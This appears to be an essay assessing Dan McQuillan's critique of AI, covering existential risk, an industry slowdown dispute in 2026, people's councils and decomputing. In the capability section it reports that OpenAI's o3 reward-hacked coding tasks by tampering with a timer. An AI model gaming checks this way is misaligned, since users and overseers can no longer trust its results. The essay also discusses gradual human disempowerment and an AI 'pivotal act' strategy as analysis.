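Transhumanism has historical links to both eugenics and existential-risk thinking. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 as a name for the hope that humanity could transcend itself, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. Nick Bostrom, whose work did much to make existential risk an academic subject, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998.

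None of this shows whether an advanced AI could escape human control. Regression has an equally bad ancestry, yet researchers use it to expose unjust systems. Wang and colleagues used it to rebuild NarxCare's overdose score, and Hoes and Gilardi used it to analyse their experiments. If Galton's beliefs discredited everything derived from his mathematics, McQuillan would lose some of the best evidence against the systems he criticises.

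An argument's ancestry can still be a reason to look for inherited assumptions. Eugenicists ranked people on a single scale of intelligence, and some versions of the argument about "superintelligence" probably depend implicitly on a similar scale. But the argument can do without one. It requires only a system that is better than people at the things that bring power, such as hacking, persuasion, planning and research, and that system could still be very bad at other things, such as understanding jokes.

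El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, addresses the existential-risk argument more directly. He examines each step in turn, from an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, to superintelligence and then to a lethal conflict with human goals. If one step fails, the argument fails, whatever its proponents believed about race.

Even as a historical account, the eugenic lineage explains only part of AGI's prominence. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, traces the term's revival to the 2010s, when companies such as OpenAI took it up and later made it central to their marketing. This commercial account better explains why AGI became prominent when it did. It also fits McQuillan's wider complaint about corporate power, and it does not assume that today's safety researchers share the eugenicists' worldview.

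### Can AI do what its makers promise?

McQuillan also dismisses the risk of extinction because he doesn't think the technology could cause it. He has written that a language model understands nothing, and he describes the promise that AI will solve everything as the desperate act of a system that has run out of credible stories about progress. Newport (2026) shares his doubts about superintelligence in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, arguing that Anthropic and OpenAI have no idea how to build it, that enlarging language models won't be nearly enough, and that the hope of AI improving itself recycles an idea from the 1960s.

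By late 2026 the general claim that AI can't deliver had become untenable. As early as July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, earning a gold-medal score. The contest's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's solutions. Even if the models didn't understand what they wrote, they solved very difficult mathematical problems, and understanding may not be necessary for doing great damage either. The results don't refute Newport, since a system could be brilliant at mathematics and still be far from superintelligent in general.

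They also don't make AI trustworthy. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes cheated on programming tasks. When asked to make a program run faster, for example, it tampered with the timer measuring its speed. Everyday work may offer fewer chances to cheat than a test with an automatic score, but even occasional cheating would matter in an office that decides who gets a benefit. McQuillan could use these results against careless public bodies, and safety researchers could use them as evidence that capable systems pursue goals their users didn't intend.

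The business evidence supports McQuillan more. Orosz (2026), in *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*, reported in March that heavier use of coding agents had brought sloppier software, more outages and sometimes slower releases. In October, IBTimes UK's *Tech Bosses Reportedly Realise AI Budgets Simply Fund Workers Churning Out Work* (2026) described doubts at Microsoft and other technology companies about repetitive, error-prone output. Kleinman notes that the industry's revenue is far below its spending. But a company can use a capable tool badly, and an industry can lose money on a technology that works, as many railway investors did in the nineteenth century. So although weak returns are a good reason to doubt sales pitches, they don't reliably show what the next model will be able to do.

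McQuillan's objection to AI doesn't depend on it being incompetent. At the film's panel discussion, he said that AI destroys jobs through its claims to automate them. An employer can sack people because of a false promise of automation, but the workers are worse off if the promise is true, because the employer won't have to hire them back.

### The 2026 slowdown dispute

If McQuillan is right about recuperation, AI companies should eventually adopt the language of the people who want to stop them, and in 2026 they did. That July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary.

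Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which asked the whole industry to slow down. According to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* (2026), the essay appeared a few days after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed with Amodei. Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, points out that the essay committed Anthropic to only the first of its three steps, which was to give outside evaluators a desk, a badge and a laptop inside the company. The other two steps were requests to everyone else.

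When Anthropic discussed a possible pause earlier in the year, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think it was "a genuine call to slow down" and that there was "zero chance" of one. After the September essay, *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), an article from The Conversation that appeared in EconoTimes, raised the possibility of a "strategic retreat". The theory of recuperation fits this suspicion well, perhaps too well, because if a company that ignores its critics is guilty and one that agrees with them is recuperating, nothing a company does could count in its favour.

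A fairer test is whether a company gives up something it wants. Anthropic gives up some secrecy by letting evaluators in, but that doesn't by itself slow anything down.

Some of the harshest criticism came from people who take the risk of extinction seriously. Coxon, who decided to leave the industry, objected to the two companies' race to develop models capable of self-improvement. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long LessWrong post dated 29 November, CA23 (2026) described the company's real plan as racing to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pausing to work on alignment, and then gambling on a "pivotal act", a drastic step meant to end the danger from rival AI projects. CA23 grants that commercial success gives Anthropic influence over policy and that its example has probably improved some competitors' safety practices, but still considers the plan deeply flawed.

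These critics make it hard to defend the film's grouping of safety figures with founders and funders. Some safety researchers do work for the companies and depend on their money. Others accuse the same companies of endangering everyone for power and profit, which is close to what McQuillan says.

### Gradual disempowerment

The two sides come closest in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit and other AI safety researchers. The paper describes an existential risk that could arise without a sudden takeover or a machine that plots against people. Governments and companies serve human interests partly because they need humans. A state depends on its citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars, and a company depends on workers and customers. If AI gradually does more of this work, the institutions can ignore people, who lose the power to strike, refuse orders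 or take their labour elsewhere. The changes can reinforce one another. For example, companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying for laws that favour it. Kulveit and colleagues fear that humanity could permanently lose its influence this way, even if every step looked reasonable to those who took it.

McQuillan would recognise much of this, since he also worries about ordinary institutions that do harm without anyone intending it. The paper could even strengthen his forecast of necropolitics, because a government loses less by neglecting people once it no longer needs their work. But McQuillan already sees the harm in the treatment of poor and racialised people, while Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with a future in which nearly everyone has lost their leverage.

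They also depend on different assumptions about the technology. The mechanism in *Gradual Disempowerment* works only if AI can replace people. If it couldn't, a government that dismissed its clerks and soldiers would soon have to rehire them, and they could bargain over the terms. By insisting that AI can't do what its promoters promise, McQuillan gives up one of the best reasons to fear the concentration of power he warns about.

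## People's councils, refusal and decomputing as alternatives

As an alternative to regulation, McQuillan wants the people an AI system affects to form their own assemblies, decide whether to accept the system, and enforce the decision themselves. Enforcement depends on strikes and refusals, which work only while an institution still needs somebody's labour, land or consent.

### How a council would work

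McQuillan describes councils in several places, which together give most of a procedure. In his article on DOGE, he suggests that a council could grow out of a union branch, a parent-teacher association or an activist group. At the invented benefits office, the clerks might call the first meeting and invite claimants. Everyone would have an equal say. In the 2018 version, which is modeled on the assemblies of ancient Athens, councils facing similar systems would also confederate. They would send deputies to a regional council and recall any who stopped representing their members.

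In *A Just Transition Means Resisting AI*, McQuillan says the council's questions should start from what people know about how the work really gets done. Clerks know which records are usually out of date, and claimants know what eight weeks without money does to a household. The council might decide that the office can use a fraud score to prompt a phone call but never to stop a payment, or that it shouldn't use one at all.

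The clerks could refuse to act on the flags if management ignored them. In his 2023 interview with Computer Weekly, McQuillan supported workplace occupations "if necessary" (the interviewer's words) and direct action against new data centres in places short of water. But he wanted most of the effort to go into building alternatives. For example, in his 2021 chapter he suggests that a government could spend money on reducing poverty and making drug treatment easier to get, instead of on a model to predict which parents will abuse their children.

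The reason for starting with claimants comes from *standpoint theory*, a feminist account of knowledge on which people at the receiving end of an institution can see things that its managers miss. For example, Robodebt, an Australian scheme that wrongly accused welfare recipients of owing money, averaged people's yearly income across fortnights, and anyone with irregular work could see the mistake. McQuillan argues in *Public policymaking*, an essay for the anti-poverty charity the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, that listening to those affected would have prevented the scandal. That seems right, but experience is a poorer guide to effects spread thinly over many people. A patient who can't get painkillers knows one harm of an opioid score but can't tell whether the score prevented overdoses elsewhere, so a council would need statistics as well as testimony.

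McQuillan also draws on *mutual aid*, in which people meet one another's needs directly instead of waiting for the state or the market, and on *prefigurative politics*, the view that a movement's methods should resemble the society it wants. So a council can't hand its decisions to a committee of experts, even if the experts would decide faster.

Local assemblies can also make cruel decisions. In *Labour's AI Action Plan*, McQuillan (2025) points out that the British regions earmarked for AI development have seen violent attacks on immigrants. A council there might vote for harsher fraud checks on migrants. McQuillan told Computer Weekly that new arrangements must be explicitly anti-fascist, which would presumably rule this out. But this requirement would also limit what a majority may decide, and in most democracies such limits are enforced by the courts, which he distrusts.

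### Citizens' juries and unions

In a citizens' jury, an organiser picks a small group of residents, often by lot, to hear evidence and make recommendations. The book counts such juries among "watered-down forms of engagement" with AI. McQuillan worries that they look democratic while the important decisions lie outside the question the jury is given. For example, a hospital might ask a jury how to explain a triage score to patients after buying the software.

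Yet according to the Computer Weekly interview, he favours "citizen assemblies or juries" to control AI in areas such as housing and welfare. The phrase is the journalist's paraphrase, so McQuillan may not have used the word "juries". Even if he did, the two positions are compatible, because in the book he objects to bodies that only advise, and the juries in the interview would challenge AI themselves in place of state enforcement.

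Lysen and Wyatt (2024), in *Refusing participation*, share some of McQuillan's doubts and question whether involving patients makes medical AI more responsible. But they also consider the objection that refusing to take part leaves the field to computer and data scientists. The patients' councils that McQuillan cites as a precedent seem to support taking part. Psychiatric patients formed them to get their accounts heard alongside those of professionals. This was a real gain, but it gave patients influence but no veto, and a well-run jury might achieve something similar.

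The book also distinguishes councils from trade unions, as Andrus and tang note. That distinction is awkward because a union won the best-known workplace limit on generative AI. The contract that ended the Writers Guild of America's 148-day strike in 2023 bars Hollywood studios from treating AI output as a writer's source material or forcing writers to use AI, and requires studios to tell writers when they give them AI-generated text. Writers may still use AI if the studio agrees. Schneider calls the strike the closest thing to a major victory over corporate AI since ChatGPT, credits "old-fashioned institutional unionism" for it, and adds that no notable popular assemblies had formed against the technology.

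McQuillan could reply that a union branch is one of the places where he expects councils to start. But the writers' success depended on things a new assembly usually lacks, including a strike fund, a legal right to bargain and the power to halt production across an industry. The writers also bargained over the terms on which studios could use AI rather than demanding that studios give it up.

### The Lucas Plan

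McQuillan's favourite precedent comes from Lucas Aerospace, a British maker of aircraft components that did about half its business in military contracts. Shop stewards (workplace union representatives) from its sites had formed a joint committee, known as the Combine. In 1974, under threat of redundancies, they met Tony Benn, the Labour government's industry secretary, who encouraged them to draw up a plan of their own. They wrote to outside experts for ideas but got very few useful replies, so they sent a questionnaire to the company's workers instead.

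The plan they published in January 1976 proposed about 150 products that the same workers could make with their existing skills, including kidney machines, heat pumps, wind turbines, hybrid power packs for vehicles and a bus that could run on roads and rails.

Management rejected the plan. The company wanted to stay in its existing business and wouldn't negotiate with the Combine, which it didn't recognise as a bargaining body. The government sympathised with the stewards but gave them no decisive help, and national union officials were wary of a committee outside their own structures. Supporters built a few prototypes, including the road-rail bus. In 1981 Lucas sacked Mike Cooley, an engineer who had helped lead the campaign. Other companies later built large industries around heat pumps, wind turbines and hybrid vehicles.

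This history supports McQuillan's claim that workers can see useful possibilities their managers miss. It also exposes the weakest part of his procedure. A council can enforce a refusal by withholding labour, but to build wind turbines it needs a factory, money and customers, and at Lucas the owners controlled all of these. The stewards failed even though they had organised workers at many sites and a minister who listened to them, and a group of benefit claimants would start with much less.

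The Lucas workers, too, wanted to keep using advanced engineering, but for different products. The nearest equivalent in AI would be engineers who demanded that their company stop building fraud scores and instead build software to find people who are missing out on benefits. Demanding that AI be redirected in this way doesn't fit well with abolishing it.

### The GKN factory

Workers at the GKN axle factory in Campi Bisenzio, near Florence, came closer to taking over production. In July 2021 the owner, the British investment company Melrose, dismissed more than 400 of them by email, and they occupied the plant. That September a Florence court blocked the dismissals because the company had bypassed the union. The workers later set up a cooperative to make cargo bikes and solar panels and raised more than €1 million in pledges from supporters.

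In 2025 the cooperative was still looking for the premises and finance it needed for full production, although McQuillan writes as if the factory had already made the switch. The workers had also gone long periods without wages. It is impressive that the occupation kept the project going for years, but it did so with help from an ordinary labour court. Neither GKN nor Lucas was a dispute about AI, so the two cases show how workers might contest a technology, but not that they could contest AI.

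### From restructuring AI to abolishing it

McQuillan used to want a different kind of AI. In an excerpt from *Towards an Anti-Fascist AI* on e-flux Conversations, he proposes "that we need to develop an antifascist AI", and in the abstract of his 2021 chapter he promises ways to "reclaim" machine learning. Goldsmiths told readers of *Resisting AI* that people's councils could "radically restructure" the technology. Schneider reads the book as already abolitionist, apart from an "olive branch" in its last pages, where McQuillan allows that AI could contribute to social change if it replaced "optimization with commonization".

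In June 2023 McQuillan told Computer Weekly that he would "basically write off AI as we currently know it", because he didn't see it improving under present social arrangements. In another interview that month he called himself an "AI abolitionist". The podcast host Alina Utrata later titled an episode with him *Abolish AI!!*. McQuillan has also written that "the idea of abolishing AI", like degrowth, leads on to other ways of organising.

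This shift creates a problem for the councils, because if residents and workers really decide whether to use a technology, some will decide to use it. A parent-teacher association might ban chatbots from homework but keep a program that reads textbooks aloud to blind pupils. An abolitionist can argue against that choice, but can't both treat the council as the final authority and consider the answer settled before it meets.

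McQuillan was calling the new programme *decomputing* by 2024. HOLO's *Dan McQuillan Considers the (Terrible) Ecology of AI* (2024) quotes him at a workshop in Malmö that June, calling it "a logic for resisting datacentres". *An anti-fascist approach to AI means decomputing* (McQuillan, 2024), presented at a University of Essex seminar that October, describes it as a combination of degrowth and decolonialism. *Degrowth* is the view that rich societies should stop pursuing economic growth and reorganise production around social and environmental needs. The decolonial part opposes an industry that takes minerals from countries such as the Democratic Republic of Congo and sends low-paid data labelling to the Global South.

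McQuillan's programme sounds more or less radical depending on the audience. In his essay for the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, addressed to policymakers, decomputing means relying less on large-scale computing, involving affected communities as much as possible, and recognising that calculation can't replace judgement. A civil servant could do all of that and still use some AI. In the January 2025 Computer Weekly article, decomputing "starts with the refusal of more data centres for AI", and no political party will help.

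### Conviviality as a test for tools

McQuillan draws on Ivan Illich, a priest and social critic who published *Tools for Conviviality* in 1973, to decide what to build instead. L'Internationale Online, a museum confederation's publishing platform, explains that Illich's idea of *conviviality* requires tools and institutions small enough for their users to understand, shape and repair, and limited enough not to make those users dependent. A bicycle, for example, largely meets these requirements.

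The degrowth researcher Andrea Vetter turned the idea into a "Matrix of Convivial Technologies", a set of questions for judging a tool, such as how it affects relations between people and how it interacts with living things. Vetter asks them about a tool's materials, manufacture and infrastructure as well as its use. McQuillan wants councils to apply these questions rigorously.

Suppose a school council compares a commercial chatbot with a small language model that runs on the school's own computer. The small model gives the school more control, since teachers can modify it and no company can withdraw it. But somebody still trained it in a data centre, on text that many writers never agreed to supply. The questions would make the council's discussion much better informed, but they wouldn't tell it how to weigh a good answer to one question against a bad answer to another. Illich considered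 the telephone convivial, even though it depended on a large network, because anyone could use it to say what they liked to whomever they chose.

McQuillan's 2026 papers set all this within a wider political breakdown. He takes the word "interregnum" from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, who used it for a time when an old order is dying and a new one cannot yet be born. In a March talk, *AI is a Morbid Symptom of the Interregnum* (2026), McQuillan called AI "a fake solution to real crises". *AI, Decomputing and the Interregnum* (2026), from April, rejects digital sovereignty, the policy of building AI under national or European control, on the grounds that it helps an emerging "technofascism", so a publicly owned data centre wouldn't satisfy him. The paper's alternative includes "deautomatisation", which roughly means taking back decisions that people have left to automatic processes.

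In September, McQuillan argued in *Beyond AI* that people can reclaim critical infrastructure without waiting for the wider system to collapse. He draws on "destituent power", the idea of making an institution irrelevant by withdrawing from it instead of seizing it, and on British cybernetics, the study of how organisations regulate themselves. He had earlier praised the cyberneticist Stafford Beer, who wanted local units to run their own affairs within larger layers of coordination. But Beer's most famous project, Cybersyn, a network for managing Chile's nationalised industries, depended on funding from Salvador Allende's government and ended with the military coup of 1973.

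### Can local refusal limit AI?

Opposition to data centres has had the most practical success of any part of decomputing. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local campaigns in the United States, valued the projects that opponents blocked or delayed between late March and June 2025 at $98 billion. That figure includes the full price of delayed projects, which may still go ahead. The climate news site Heatmap counted cancellations, a stricter measure, and found at least 25 that followed local opposition in 2025, about four times as many as in 2024.

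These campaigns show that residents can stop very rich companies, but not that they should bypass the authorities. McQuillan calls it fruitless to appeal to officials to follow the rules and prefers directly democratic assemblies. But many of the American victories were won at packed public hearings, planning boards and elected councils, where campaigners seem to have succeeded by making officials afraid to vote yes.

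In his 2025 article, McQuillan says that Labour's decision to designate data centres as critical national infrastructure lets ministers override local planning objections. Ministers could already take over planning decisions, but they did override local opposition, as he expected. In May 2025 the government approved a data centre at Abbots Langley in Hertfordshire that the district council had refused.

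A developer whose project is refused can also move it elsewhere or go ahead on the same site on different terms. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of Project Blue, a huge data-centre development that wanted the city's water. The developer kept the site, which lay outside the city limits, and switched to a cooling system that needs far less water. Residents won something valuable but didn't stop the project. McQuillan's best answer to this problem is the confederation of councils, since a developer can't play one town off against another if both refuse. The confederation would have to reach across borders, and none yet exists on anything near the scale of the industry.

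Critics also say that councils can't bind global companies. That is true of an assembly that only passes resolutions, but an assembly doesn't always need to bind the company. If it persuades a benefits office not to buy a fraud-scoring system, the seller loses that customer wherever the seller is based. The Hollywood writers did bind some global companies by contract. Neither tactic would stop a company from training a new model and selling it to someone else.

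In *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough* (2026), the programmer and environmentalist Alice Cecile agrees with many of McQuillan's complaints, including those about surveillance, job losses and exploited labour. But Cecile argues that people can't uninvent AI or boycott it out of existence, and that such refusal might help but isn't enough.

Refusal can also do harm. McQuillan mostly denies this, because he thinks AI can't deliver what its makers promise. But suppose a hospital has too few radiologists and a model that reads scans well. McQuillan would tell the hospital to hire more doctors. If turning down the model frees the money to do so, he may well be right. If the money never comes, patients wait longer for a diagnosis, and the council that refused the model has made them worse off. The council would need to compare the model with what will actually happen without it, which may be very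 different from what ought to happen. Carrigan (2024), in *Against Dan McQuillan's AI realism and for Holly Lewis's AI realism*, endorses an approach closer to this. In Lewis's version, critics would learn how the technology works and examine their own intuitions, including any that lead them to vilify or idealise it.

### Decomputing and the campaign for a pause

Others besides McQuillan want to stop AI development. PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, wants an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers know how to make them safe and keep them under democratic control. Its members fear human extinction, a concern McQuillan dismisses. Both could still object to the same data centre, because companies need large data centres to train the models PauseAI fears and to run the services McQuillan opposes. In December 2025 Senator Bernie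 Sanders called for a national moratorium on new AI data centres, a measure both could support.

McQuillan and PauseAI would disagree about what should happen next. Development could resume after a pause if researchers met the condition for ending it. McQuillan objects to the industry's scale, labour and political effects, so proof that a model was safe wouldn't satisfy him. PauseAI could leave the benefits office's fraud score alone, since it poses no extinction risk. The campaigners also want governments to negotiate and enforce the treaty. McQuillan expects those governments to become more authoritarian, and he would see a state with the power to police all advanced computing as a danger in itself.

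Partial success is also worth much more to McQuillan than to PauseAI. If one office stops scoring its claimants for fraud, they are better off even if every other office continues. But if one country stops training frontier models and its rivals continue, the risk of extinction may hardly fall. Pause campaigners therefore seek a treaty, though one is hard to get, while McQuillan can start with a single workplace.
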